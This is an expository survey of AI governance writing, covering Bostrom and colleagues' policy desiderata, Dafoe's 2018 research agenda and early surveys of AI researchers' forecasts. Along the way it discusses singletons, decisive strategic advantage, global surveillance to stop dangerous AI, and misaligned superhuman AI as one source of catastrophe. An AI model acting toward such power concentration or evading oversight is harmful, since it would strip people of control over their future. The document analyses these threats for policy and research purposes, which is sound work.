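World output in 2017 was about $81 trillion at market exchange rates, so the income would have cost nearly four times everything the world produced. If $304 trillion is to be only 5% of output, total output has to be

$304 trillion ÷ 0.05 = $6,080 trillion,

or about 6 quadrillion dollars. That is 75 times the 2017 figure. Economists also measure output at purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in prices between countries. By that measure, world output in 2017 was $128 trillion, and the required increase is a factor of about 48, which Bostrom and colleagues round to 50.

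Six doublings multiply output by 64, roughly in the middle of this range. Over the past century, output per person has doubled about every 35 years, and at that rate six doublings would take 210 years. Hanson has argued that after human-level machines arrive in the form of emulated brains, output could double every year or even every month. The income would then be affordable in six years or six months. The arithmetic is correct, but how soon anyone could pay the income depends almost entirely on this growth forecast.

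The LessWrong notes on the paper give the share of output as 0.00001%, a much stronger claim. At that share, the economy would have to be about 38 million times its 2017 size, which would take 25 doublings.

The calculation also assumes a fixed population of 7.6 billion humans. If digital persons were entitled to the same income and could copy themselves freely, no amount of growth would keep that income at $40,000 for long. A basic income therefore depends on the population policy in the next group of desiderata.

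Vast wealth changes what donors should aim for. Today it matters a good deal whether a generous person gives somewhat more or less. In the paper's most extreme case, a country is so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone on Earth an excellent life, so whether it gives 0.1% or 10% matters much less than whether it gives anything. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the priority would be to reduce the chance that generosity falls to zero, even if this did not raise the average level of generosity. The windfall clause of 2020 gave companies a concrete way to promise such a share.

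### Conditional stabilization

The reasons for this desideratum resemble those Bostrom gave for a singleton in 2005. Superintelligence might help people discover a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build once somebody has invented it. Developers might race and neglect safety. Countries might compete by removing protections for digital workers, because any country that kept those protections would lose business. Bostrom and colleagues think that some of these failures would be impossible to prevent without effective global coordination, and that stopping a doomsday device might require extreme forms of agreement, surveillance and restraint.

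The desideratum is that if a catastrophic coordination failure would occur without drastic measures, somebody takes those measures in time. Bostrom and colleagues add that this might require a feasible option "to establish a singleton", to intensively surveil the whole world, or to strictly suppress dangerous technology and knowledge. In a footnote, they define a singleton by the two powers from the 2005 note. In another, they explain that stabilization could mean central control of one dangerous technology, or monitoring that detects and stops any attempt to use it destructively. For this they cite Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world", which was still in preparation.

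The condition makes a singleton much easier to accept. In 2005, Bostrom presented a singleton as a general solution to coordination problems and predicted that one would probably form. The desiderata paper contains no such prediction and presents a singleton as one of several emergency measures. A reader who thinks the emergency will never come can still agree that the world should be ready for it.

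But someone would need to have the power to stabilize the world before it was needed. If a cheap doomsday device were about to spread, governments could not start from nothing to negotiate a world government or build a surveillance network. The condition limits when people may use that power, but it does not stop them from building it earlier, when nobody knows whether it will be necessary. Bostrom and colleagues partly accept this. They write that one way to prepare would be to prefer "development pathways that empower some actor with a decisive strategic advantage", which that actor could use to stabilize the world if necessary.

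They do not say who should decide whether the condition holds, what evidence would be enough, or how the measures would end. These questions are hard because acting too late could mean extinction, while acting on a false alarm could put a permanent regime in place for no reason. The evidence would often be poor, since there are no past cases of a technology destroying the world. The actor with the power to stabilize would also have an interest in concluding that the condition had been met. If a singleton can be permanent, as Bostrom suggested in 2005, emergency measures could easily remain in place after the emergency ended.

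Bostrom and colleagues also recommend milder preparations. They want scholars and philanthropists to study global governance and the possibilities for world government. They suggest that policymakers practise on existing coordination problems and that international forums spend more time on hypothetical ones. In the January 2017 slides, Bostrom favoured openness "for now". For later, he wanted trusted leading groups to coordinate their research or, ideally, pool it, and to be able to withhold scientific results until sharing them was safe. They would also make a credible commitment to share benefits and influence. Such a coalition could have some of the protective power of a single winner, though Bostrom does not explain in the slides how outsiders would hold it to its promises.

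Even the sympathetic reader who wrote the LessWrong notes said that global surveillance "seems terrible on the face of it" and that there were probably more fine-grained ways to think about it. The objection is good because how much surveillance is needed depends on the technology. If a weapon needs a large factory, inspectors could watch the factories, but if one person could make it at home, they might have to watch everyone. The desideratum covers both cases without distinguishing them, even though the first would be much easier to reconcile with a free society.

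### Concentrated power and weakened consent

Several of the other desiderata, most clearly continuity, are in tension with conditional stabilization. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two ways in which superintelligence could change who holds wealth and power. In "concentration", wealth and power become more unequally distributed, and in the extreme case one nation, organisation or person owns and controls everything. In "permutation", people change places, so those who are rich or powerful today may not be afterwards. Bostrom and colleagues argue that extreme versions of both are more likely in a machine intelligence revolution than in ordinary times, though they do not claim that either is likely.

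The policy desiderata paper describes four ways AI could concentrate wealth or power. Machines that replace workers would shift income from wages to capital, which is less evenly distributed. Unpredictable technological change would make some investors and firms rich and ruin others. The first developer of superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage and determine the future alone. Finally, automated security and surveillance could let a regime stay in power without support from the public or even other elites, and its members could then keep more of the country's wealth.

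The last two are also tools of stabilization. The benefits and dangers of a singleton appear in the 2005 note as arguments for and against the same thing, but in the desiderata paper they are in separate groups, which makes the conflict between them easier to miss.

The continuity desideratum, that a good policy should keep concentration from being "unnecessarily large", does little to resolve the disagreement over whether a singleton is needed. Someone who believes that only a singleton can prevent a catastrophe and someone who doubts the danger could both endorse it and still disagree completely about what to do, because they disagree about whether the concentration is necessary.

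Later work gives concentration of power more attention. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same extreme case, in which almost all global power ends up with a single country, company or person, and considers routes to it that don't require an emergency. One is automated militaries, which could make coups more likely. Another is for a company or country with a temporary lead to make it permanent, for instance by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or by shaping regulation in its own favour.

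Many actions are acceptable only if the other party consents. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost any unaided human into almost any deal, so that consent would prove very little. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian approved the deal. The same problem would affect any attempt to form a singleton by voluntary agreement, because an actor with such a system could get almost everyone to sign.

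Political participation might also lose some of its justification. People value it partly because it brings more information into decisions and ensures that different interests count. A superintelligent AI might gather the information better and predict people's preferences without asking them. Participation might still be valuable in itself, or it might seem quaint if voters only made the results worse. Bostrom and colleagues use the example, without taking a side, to show that familiar norms will need to be examined afresh and that some may need more protection than they have now.

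The demand for speed adds to the tension. The paper calls for political systems that could change constitutions quickly and "impose global governance arrangements" much faster than countries now negotiate treaties. Fast decisions leave less time for consultation, and global arrangements are hard to impose with everyone's consent. As an alternative, the paper allows for slowing AI development until ordinary decision-making can keep up, which is similar to the joint slowdown that companies discussed in 2026. Slowing down fits better with consent and continuity, but it conflicts with the wish for rapid progress and also requires considerable coordination.

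Bostrom and colleagues do not rank the twelve desiderata or claim that the list is complete. They say a strong proposal would satisfy all of them to a high degree. The lack of a ranking follows from their method, which shows the direction in which policy should move, such as toward more stability or more dispersed power, but not how much weight each goal should get when they conflict. For example, a policy that helps one careful project build a large lead would probably do well on safety, speed and conditional stabilization, and badly on continuity. A policy that gives many countries equal access to advanced AI would do better on continuity but make it harder for anyone to stop a catastrophe. The list helps people notice what each policy sacrifices, but it is not enough to decide between them.

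A footnote mentions two ways to achieve epsilon-magnanimity. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence over the future, or one extremely powerful actor could happen to be generous. The first could happen in a multipolar world or in a singleton with a good deal of internal diversity. If a single project won everything, people would have to rely on the second, and they would have no remedy if the project turned out not to be generous.

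### How neutral the paper is

Bostrom and colleagues claim to be only "somewhat neutral" among common moral views, ideologies and the private interests of influential actors. The claim holds up best for AI safety. Almost everyone loses if superintelligence destroys humanity, so nearly all of these views and interests support moving policy in the same direction.

The argument holds up less well for redistribution. The example of the $40,000 income is persuasive because growth makes the income cheap, but someone who thinks that taxing one person to support another is always wrong has an objection unrelated to cost. The paper contains a parallel case, in which a planner who cares slightly about animals restricts factory farming once society is rich enough, while a planner who does not care at all never does, because greater wealth cannot create a concern that is absent. Bostrom and colleagues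 limit epsilon-magnanimity to causes that face little objection apart from cost, which keeps the argument valid but leaves out some of the people the method is supposed to include. Those people might still accept voluntary gifts.

Continuity favours people who are already doing well. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote about a lottery in which everyone puts in their possessions and draws someone else's. If the exchange caused no disruption, the poor could expect to gain and the rich to lose. They reply that people who support redistribution for unselfish reasons would rather reduce inequality than have a few of the poor trade places with the rich. That may be true, but it gives a self-interested poor person no reason to reject the exchange, and the method is supposed to respect private interests too.

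The goal of conditional stabilization is neutral between value systems, since most people want to prevent the destruction of the world, but the means are much less neutral. Someone who thinks a permanent world tyranny would be just as bad may judge that building the capacity for a singleton makes the future worse on balance, and so want policy to move in the opposite direction.

The LessWrong user who wrote the notes took the method to depend on facts mattering separately from values. A commenter replied that it needs a stronger assumption, that facts matter in a *shared* way. If one person cares mostly about material consumption and another about dignity and relationships, the same fact may affect their priorities in barely related ways. This is the lookup-table problem again, and Bostrom and colleagues answer it only with examples. They do not take a set of real ideologies and check whether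 each one shifts as they predict.

The notes' author had another doubt about the "special circumstances", expecting the desiderata on allocation and process to apply to any great technological revolution, including the industrial one. Only the groups on efficiency and population seemed to the author to depend much on the details of AI. Overall the author found the paper cautious and reasonable but was unsure of its purpose. The author's best guess was that Bostrom was starting a policy group led by Dafoe and had written down the policy implications of *Superintelligence* as a starting point.

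The philosopher Symons (2025) reviewed the whole Oxford volume in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. He called the chapter fascinating but thought parts of it depended on unrealistic predictions that superintelligence was imminent. This is not quite fair, since Bostrom and colleagues assume only that it could arrive this century, and they openly present this as an assumption. Symons also gives a good reason to read the chapter without accepting the assumption. He compares superintelligence to the "state of nature", the imagined condition without government that early modern philosophers used to think about what governments are for. For example, ordinary economic growth also changes what rich countries owe to poor ones, so that question remains even if the enormous growth never comes.

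Another LessWrong commenter doubted that governments could do any of this. The commenter argued that developers who expected either utopia or extinction within five years would not fear prison, that an inspector with a checklist could not tell a careful project from a reckless one, and that in practice governments could only fund AI research or smash the hardware. The commenter offered no evidence, but the desiderata do depend on one another, because a government that cannot recognise a dangerous project cannot know when to stabilize the world. Bostrom and colleagues ask for decision-makers who understand the technology well enough to choose the right experts and follow their arguments, but leave the question of how to create such institutions to further research.

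## The 2018 research agenda for AI governance

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn left open which institutions could satisfy their twelve desiderata. Dafoe included that question in a research agenda that he drafted in July 2017 and finished in August 2018. The 53-page agenda consists mostly of questions, and he warns readers not to expect strong advice on which to take up first. In the *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe called it the most comprehensive attempt so far to introduce researchers to the field.

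The agenda includes Bostrom's ideas, mostly as research questions, but does not use the word "singleton". Dafoe also describes conditions under which the world could manage without anything as drastic as a singleton.

### A talk about war and AI

In 2017, while still teaching at Yale, Dafoe gave a talk in Boston on what he called "AI grand strategy". He was speaking to effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Dafoe had studied the causes of war, and he began by asking which wars a researcher should study. Civil wars are the most common, but the two world wars account for most of the deaths. The sizes of wars roughly follow a power law, meaning that huge wars are rare but can do most of the damage. If the pattern continues past the largest wars on record, most of the expected harm comes from wars that would kill a billion people or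 more.

Nobody has data on such wars, as Dafoe acknowledged, so the conclusion depends on extending the curve well beyond the evidence. He then went further, to human extinction. If a billion people were alive at any one time for the next billion years, and each lived for about a century, the total would be

1 billion × 1 billion ÷ 100 = 10,000 trillion lives.

On these figures, cutting the chance of extinction by one in ten trillion would save a thousand lives on average. Dafoe told the audience to treat the numbers as an aid to thinking and not to take them too seriously. But his agenda is based on the same reasoning, and is about the worst things AI could do, however unlikely.

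In the podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe said he used to reassure friends by pointing out that machines were still worse than humans at the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol, who had expected to win by a near-landslide. In the Boston talk, Dafoe used Lee's defeat as an allegory and said that humanity should try to have at least a few years' notice before machines overtake people at tasks that decide who holds power.

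An audience member asked why the world shouldn't just stop developing AI if it was so dangerous. Dafoe answered that stopping was politically infeasible and that AI might cure diseases such as Alzheimer's. Another listener asked what a governing board for AI would look like. Dafoe had no blueprint, but he thought any organisation building advanced AI should have a written constitution, enough transparency for outsiders to check that it was following the constitution, and a peaceful way to replace its leaders. Bostrom's 2005 note had not described a peaceful way to remove a bad singleton.

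The project went through several names. It was "The Global Politics of the AI Revolution" in a 2017 Oxford Talks seminar listing and "AI Governance Research Landscape" in a reading list by Zwetsloot (2018). The move from "strategy" to "governance" fits the content, since a grand strategy usually belongs to one power trying to survive or win, while most of the agenda is about rules that many powers could accept. However, Dafoe used the two terms almost interchangeably.

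### The problem and four ways it could end badly

In the agenda, Dafoe defines the AI governance problem as how to devise global norms, policies and institutions that best ensure that people develop and use advanced AI for good. He illustrates it with a scenario set a year in the future, in which a leading lab sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, the lab expects to reach superhuman ability within 6 to 24 months in some area that matters for power, such as hacking, persuasion or AI research itself. Nobody knows which ability will come first or how hard it will be to make the system safe. Dafoe asks what the lab should do and what governments should have arranged beforehand. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, his slides for a 2017 machine learning workshop, he listed a more urgent version as the "Deployment Problem", in which the breakthrough comes tomorrow.

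Dafoe names four sources of catastrophe. Robust totalitarianism could arise if lie detection, cheap sensors, social manipulation and autonomous weapons let rulers do without public support. Many authoritarian governments have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on crowds, and a robot army would remove that protection. Great powers could go to war, perhaps with nuclear weapons, if one of them feared that AI was about to shift the balance of power or if a crisis escalated faster than humans could manage. Somebody could build a superhuman AI that does not share human values, which is more likely if labs or countries are racing each other. Even if the world escapes these three, competition could slowly erode what people care about, because anyone who puts their real goals ahead of competing loses wealth and power to those who don't.

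Arms races and the erosion of values by competition were already on Bostrom's 2005 list. The role of surveillance changed most. In 2005, Bostrom included surveillance and lie detection among the technologies that could make a singleton easier to create, while the agenda first mentions them as tools of a dictator. Totalitarianism is also the only one of the agenda's four catastrophes that isn't at least partly a coordination failure, since the dictator gets what he wants.

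Dafoe nevertheless treats all four as negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast recorded as the agenda came out, he explained that the reach of a harm should determine who makes the rules. If the harm from some use of AI is local, a town or an even smaller group should make them, so that the rules suit the people who live under them and other towns can learn from the results. Harm that affects a whole country needs national rules. If the harm crosses borders, countries have to negotiate, and they can no longer learn by trying different policies side by side.

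The principle of subsidiarity gives authority to the lowest level that can deal with a problem, rather than starting with a single agency at the top. But Dafoe thinks most of AI's externalities are international, so applying the principle to AI soon moves authority above the local level.

Dafoe gives several reasons for writing more about risks than about opportunities. Risks often have to be anticipated earlier, markets are less likely to deal with them, and many people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. He focuses on extreme risks rather than moderate ones because he is writing for scholars, policymakers and donors who already give priority to extreme stakes. In the 2017 slides, he called it a common misunderstanding that this focus implies disaster is likely. It is enough, he argued, that there are risks "which attention could mitigate".

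A reader who doubts that superhuman AI will come soon may still find some of the risks credible. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that several could arise even if AI research stopped at its 2017 level and people only added data, sensors and computing power. For example, better analysis of sensor data might reveal where most missile submarines are. Nuclear powers rely on those submarines to survive a first strike and retaliate, so a state that could find them might be tempted to attack, and a state that feared losing its own might be tempted to fire early.

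The agenda covers "transformative AI", meaning AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. Dafoe set the threshold below the scale of the industrial revolution so that researchers would not overlook changes that start small. He notes that the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people who saw them.

### Three clusters of research

Dafoe compares the field to planning a new city. Studying the technical landscape is like learning the price and strength of steel. Studying AI politics is like learning what developers, residents and businesses want and how they could end up harming one another, and work on AI ideal governance is like drawing up a plan that all of them might accept.

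Work on the technical landscape covers what AI could do, how soon, and how hard it would be to make it safe. AI politics ranges from unemployment and public opinion to trade and war. In ideal governance, researchers ask what people should build if everyone could cooperate. An earlier summary, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), called this third cluster "AI governance". The word "ideal" separates the search for a good plan from the study of what powerful people will do. In slides from 2019, Dafoe added a fourth area, policy, which the agenda had mostly left out.

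The clusters depend on one another. Whether a treaty is possible depends partly on whether inspectors can tell a safe AI system from a dangerous one, which only technical work can settle. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that the field needed "a social science of the AI revolution". He said some political scientists might find this difficult because nobody can run an experiment on the future. He wanted researchers to choose methods that suited the question, and compared doing the reverse to looking for lost keys only where the lamp shines.

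### What researchers could measure

Much of the technical cluster concerns things that people can count. Dafoe suggests that the main inputs to AI progress are computing power, talent, data, insight and money, and he wants researchers to track them for each important company and country. The figures he cites for computing power show why. The amount used to train leading systems had doubled every 3.5 months for about five years, nearly an elevenfold increase each year, while the computing power that a dollar buys was doubling only every three to five years. If both figures are right, most of the growth came from using far more hardware rather than cheaper hardware, and could continue only as long as somebody was willing to pay for it.

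Counting inputs would also help people judge whether progress could suddenly jump. In a footnote, Dafoe uses a simple formula in which progress depends on whichever of three inputs is scarcest:

progress = min(X, Y, Z).

If input X is 0 while inputs Y and Z are both 1, there is no progress. Once X rises to 1, progress jumps from 0 to 1 because the other inputs are already in place. Dafoe calls such an unused supply of inputs an "overhang". For instance, there might be enough computers to run a very capable AI long before anyone finds the right algorithm. He also told Wiblin and Harris that training a system could take up to 100 million times as much computing power as running it. A lab that trained one human-level system might therefore be able to run ten million copies on the same machines.

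An appendix describes what makes a good target for forecasting an important event, such as AI coming close to replacing most office workers. The target should be something people can observe, such as a high score on a test. Dafoe wants a target that AI systems will very likely reach if the event is near and very likely miss otherwise. A test fails the second condition if a company can train a system narrowly to pass it. He also prefers targets with a probability near 50%. Learning whether a 50% event happened provides one bit of information, while a 1% event provides about 0.08 bits on average, because people already expected it not to happen.

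The quantity most directly relevant to the singleton is Dafoe's "safety production function", which describes how much safety a developer gets from a given amount of money, talent, computing power or testing time. He groups opinions about it by how much preventing catastrophe would add to the cost of developing a system: 1 to 10% on the easy view, 10 to 100% on the medium view, and more than 100% on the hard view. He compares the hard case to building a rocket for a moon landing without any test launches.

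People who hold the medium view can disagree about the outcome. Some expect companies to pay the extra cost because they don't want accidents, or because lawsuits and regulation will force them to after a few accidents. Others expect humanity to muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons. The pessimists think that competition and overconfidence will leave developers too little time. Dafoe illustrates their view with a hypothetical engineer who says the problem would not be hard with two years to work on the finished system, but would be almost impossible without that time.

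The 2013 race model uses a very simple safety production function, in which each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. The 2017 slides show how much remains unknown. One question is whether engineers can do the safety work alongside the rest, or only at the end, when a delay would make the leader fall behind. Another is whether a developer can prove to outsiders that a system is safe. Rivals may also disagree about what "safe" means, which would make an agreement difficult even if safety required little sacrifice.

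Dafoe concludes from this that the world "will not have to resort to radical institutional innovation" if safety requires little sacrifice and being slightly ahead brings little reward, but that it may need more extreme solutions if safety requires a large sacrifice and small leads bring large rewards. Bostrom had proposed a singleton as a general solution to coordination problems, and later as a response to emergencies. On Dafoe's account, how radical the solution should be depends on engineering and economics. But nobody can measure how much sacrifice it takes to make superhuman AI safe before such an AI exists. "We don't know" is one of the positions Dafoe lists, and governments might have to choose their institutions before anyone can justify a more definite answer.

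Dafoe also wants to know the strategic properties of new capabilities. A technology is defence-biased if attacking takes more resources than defending, and destruction-biased if it makes things easy to destroy but hard to capture. First-mover advantages push everyone to build and use a technology quickly. He observes that defence-biased technology generally makes a multipolar world more stable, so it weakens the case for a singleton. He includes Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" as the extreme case, which is more likely if attacking takes few resources and moving first brings an advantage. Dafoe does not predict that anyone will get such an advantage.

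Public opinion is easier to measure than most of these things, and it can surprise governments. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, American intelligence agencies already knew about Soviet progress. President Eisenhower's administration, which did not want a space race, tried and failed to convince the public that the launch was unimportant. Within months the United States had reorganised its technology policy and created the research agency now known as DARPA. Dafoe suggests surveys that describe possible events and ask people how they would react. He also suggests studying groups who have already lost jobs to machines or lived under new forms of surveillance, since their reactions may show how larger populations will respond.

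### When rivals might cooperate

Dafoe considers it imperative to find ways to avoid or end an AI race. He treats the 2013 model's best-known result, that a narrow lead is more dangerous than a wide one, as a claim that still needs testing. In a footnote, he cites a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the competitors are far apart.

Dafoe writes that international cooperation often begins with informal norms, then moves to weak treaties and finally to permanent institutions. Norms can arise without a signed agreement but tend to be crude, while treaties can specify who must do what but require more cooperation to begin with. He offers six conjectures about when states will manage to cooperate over transformative AI.

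| Cooperation is more likely if | Dafoe's view of AI in 2018 |
|---|---|
| The parties see large gains from a deal or large dangers without one | Promising, if they come to see an unrestricted race as a threat to human existence |
| They otherwise trust each other | Promising, because China and the West were on better terms than rivals in earlier arms races |
| They agree on what compliance means | Unpromising |
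| Anyone can verify compliance easily, publicly and quickly | Unpromising, though new technology might help |
| A party that gets cheated does not lose much | Unpromising, though new technology might help |
| The parties have little other reason to cheat | Unpromising |

The fifth condition depends partly on "breakout time", the time a cheater needs to turn a violation into a dangerous advantage. The other parties can notice and respond if this takes years, but if it takes a week, each has to worry every day that the agreement has already failed.

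A comparison with nuclear technology helps explain the low marks. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for controlling atomic energy, tried to identify activities that no country would need unless it was considering a bomb, so that inspectors could concentrate on them. AI offers no such boundary, Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris, because a powerful system built for one task can often do another that is dangerous. The rewards are also much greater. Nuclear power was useful, but countries could do without it, whereas he expects AI to transform every part of the economy.

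AI might also make some agreements easier to keep. It could act as a mediator or help to monitor compliance. Certain kinds of encryption allow a computer to analyse data without anyone seeing it, so an inspector might be able to detect a violation while the state or company kept its other secrets. Dafoe also asks whether engineers could separate a system's goals from its capabilities. Outsiders could then check what a system is for without learning how it works, which its owner would most want to hide. He presents all these ideas as possibilities that needed more research.

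The conjectures are plausible but untested. Dafoe does not weight them or compare them with past negotiations, so readers cannot tell whether two favourable conditions can make up for four unfavourable ones. Some of the conditions could also conflict. For instance, a state that believes AI could destroy humanity has more reason to want an agreement, but it may also believe that AI could bring world domination, which makes cheating more tempting.

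### Four models for an international institution

If rivals cannot rely on each other, they might turn to a third party. Dafoe describes four models, each more powerful than the last.

An international safety agency would only set standards. Dafoe considers it feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, because everyone needs to know what counts as compliance before anyone can check it. A stronger model, resembling the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency, would also verify compliance and rule on violations, after which member states could impose sanctions. A still stronger institution would have enough power of its own to enforce cooperation.

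The strongest model takes its name from the Atomic Development Authority, the body that would have run dangerous nuclear activities under the Baruch Plan of 1946. An AI version would develop the technology itself, hold a monopoly on it and be sufficiently independent of the great powers. Dafoe said in the 2018 interview that the world "almost had strong global governance" of nuclear weapons, and he mainly blamed Stalin and the Soviet Union for the failure. He added that this did not cleanly test whether binding international control could work. Later research from his centre examined the Baruch Plan in more detail.

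A standards agency has neither of the two powers in Bostrom's 2005 definition of a singleton, and a great power could ignore its advice. An institution that relied on sanctions might hurt a violator, but other states would have to impose them, and the institution could not protect itself if those states lost interest. An enforcement agency would come close to being a singleton only if it could overrule the United States or China, which would require more force than any international body has ever had.

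An authority with a monopoly on advanced AI is harder to classify. A monopoly on uranium would have left governments with their armies and nearly all of their economies. But if AI is used throughout the economy and determines who wins wars, as Dafoe thinks it might, the only organisation allowed to develop it could gain both of Bostrom's powers. That would make it a singleton or something very close to one, whatever its founders intended. Dafoe does not make this comparison, but he says the stronger governance models need great care in their design. Powerful states would want assurance before giving up so much, and the institution would have to be competent, well motivated and able to resist a slide into totalitarianism.

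This route to a singleton requires consent, since the great powers would have to create the authority themselves. That makes it less frightening than conquest, but also less likely. Dafoe asks what could persuade great powers to give up so much control, but has no answer.

### What remains of the singleton

The most direct traces of Bostrom's idea are in a short paragraph just after the four models, on other ways to escape a race. Dafoe asks whether one side could form a winning coalition, or one that includes everyone. He then asks whether one or several racers could carry out a "unilateral 'stabilization' of the world" without risking catastrophe. This is close to the route in *Superintelligence*, where a project with a decisive lead uses it to take control, but Dafoe poses it as a question and adds a warning. He says the chapter on ideal governance discusses the desirable properties of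 a "candidate world hegemon" (a hegemon is a power that dominates all others).

The chapter discusses how to design good global institutions in general. It never mentions a hegemon or describes what a state or company should be like before anyone trusts it to stabilize the world. Dafoe calls ideal governance the least developed of the three clusters, both in his text and in the field, so he may simply not have written that part. The agenda also omits the project title "Unipolar versus multipolar outcomes", which appears in the 2017 slides. But his recommended reading includes the chapters of *Superintelligence* on decisive strategic advantage and on multipolar scenarios, so he was still interested in the subject.

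Dafoe comes closest to Bostrom in a passage on how institutions should prevent disasters from misaligned AI and stop people from developing other technologies that create extreme risks. This may require central control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down. He writes that a cooperating multipolar world might manage this, but "it may require concentration of power and authority". He then asks, "What are the least infringing possible stabilization arrangements?"

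Courts in many countries use a similar test when a government restricts a right. The government must show both that its aim is important and that no milder measure would achieve it. Applied to AI, the test rules out watching the whole population if inspecting large computing centres would be enough. This answers the LessWrong reader who wanted something more fine-grained than global surveillance. But applying the test requires knowing which milder measures would work, and it could still permit total surveillance if nothing else would work.

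Dafoe also states the underlying conflict more plainly than Bostrom and colleagues did. He repeats all their desiderata except the two about digital minds and population, then names two principles that are in tension. "Security" includes AI safety and conditional stabilization, and "autonomy" includes freedom, continuity and sovereignty. He does not say how to trade one against the other.

To keep a powerful institution from going bad, he turns to the ordinary tools of constitutional government, such as elections, independent courts, protected rights, federalism and the division of power. He wants the field to recruit political scientists who already study these tools rather than "reinvent good governance". In the Future of Life Institute podcast, he said the fundamental problem of politics is how to build a "leviathan", a powerful organisation, that does not abuse its power. He said many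 countries have done this fairly well, but that AI gives the leviathan much better tools for surveillance and coercion.

These safeguards partly answer Bostrom's eggs-in-one-basket objection by dividing power inside an institution, so that a bad leader has to overcome courts, legislatures and regional governments. A world authority would still not face the outside pressure that restrains bad states.

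Power could also become concentrated without any plan to stabilize the world. Rose Hadshar, a researcher whom Dafoe thanks in the agenda, later discussed this in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She worried about military seizures of power, but also expected messier economic changes to matter, such as AI making some people or a whole industry extremely rich. A constitution that guards only against coups would not address such changes.

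Dafoe gives two reasons to start on ideal governance early, even though it sounds remote. If people can agree on an appealing plan, they have less reason to race. Commitments are also easier to make while the stakes are low and nobody knows who will own the wealth that AI creates, a point Bostrom made in 2005 about sharing benefits. The agenda's main text ends with a call for a simple vision of what everyone could gain from cooperation. Dafoe's only suggestion for that vision is a one-word footnote, "Paretotopia?" The word combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", economists' term for a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

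### Premises that have dated

Parts of the agenda are now out of date. In 2018, Dafoe wrote that AI systems were still narrow and failed at simple common-sense questions, such as working out which person a pronoun refers to. He also thought that an AI able to advise ordinary citizens on politics might arrive late, perhaps only with human-level intelligence. Language models now answer such common-sense questions easily, and a single model can translate, write software, do advanced mathematics and discuss an election.

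He wrote that powerful abilities might arrive gradually over decades, which would help people prepare, or suddenly and with little warning. But much of the agenda is more useful in the gradual case. He pointed out, for instance, that work on the order in which different abilities will appear would be largely wasted if they all came at once. Progress since then has been somewhere in between. Language models improved at many tasks together, which fits his suggestion that a common capability might unlock many others, but they are still much better at some tasks than at others.

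The agenda also describes basic AI research as open, because scientists want recognition and have a strong tradition of publishing. Dafoe expected this might change if governments or companies came to see AI as dangerous or strategically important. Leading companies now keep many details of their best systems secret, which makes the inputs to AI progress harder to measure and compliance with any agreement harder to verify.

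The premise about China has held up worst. Dafoe counted relatively cooperative relations between China and the West as one of the few conditions favouring an agreement. The evidence was mixed even in 2018, and elsewhere in the agenda he mentions President Trump's trade war and Western fears that China was extracting technology from foreign firms. GovAI's *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, a later study of how states have dealt with emerging technologies, predicted that governments would increasingly control AI through tools such as export controls. The United States has since restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and by 2025 RAND's collection on the subject opened with the expectation that the race between the two countries would intensify. Trust is now one of the conditions working against an agreement. Perceptions of the danger may have become a little more favourable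 to one, at least among the company employees who called for a joint slowdown in 2026.

Dafoe also thought that domestic politics would generally matter less if human-level AI came within ten years, presumably because voters and legislatures move slowly. The dispute over that joint slowdown suggests otherwise, since the companies faced legal and political obstacles at home before they needed any foreign government's agreement.

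## Surveys of AI researchers and of the American public

In his agenda, Dafoe called for better forecasts of AI progress and for studies of public opinion, and he and his colleagues had already started on both. Between 2016 and 2019 they surveyed AI researchers twice and the American public once. They asked when machines might outperform people, how badly that could turn out, and which institutions people would trust with advanced AI. The last question is relevant to the singleton because a central authority would need at least some people to accept it.

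### The 2016 survey of researchers

FHI had already polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, when Müller and Bostrom sent them a short questionnaire for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked about a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after such a machine was built.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, used a stricter definition, under which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In May and June 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, the year before. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views would not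 be the main ones to reply. Of those invited, 352 (21%) replied.

Each respondent gave three points on a timeline, such as the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 10% chance of HLMI after 9 years, in 2025, and a 50% chance after 45 years, in 2061.

The second date depends heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The average forecast reached 50% only after 122 years, in 2138. This date should be close to the one for all tasks, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Respondents from North America expected it to take about 124 years to automate one occupation, AI researcher, but only 74 years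 for machines to be better at every task.

Half the respondents named a year for each probability, and the other half named a probability for each year. Both formats describe the same curve, but people who named years gave dates about 29% nearer, after adjusting for region, seniority and other factors. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two.

Respondents' forecasts differed most by region. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 for those who had been undergraduates in North America. The figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Seniority and number of citations did not predict people's answers. If governments shared these views, China would have much more reason than the United States to want an early agreement, or to hurry. But many of the Asian respondents worked outside Asia,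 and none represented a government.

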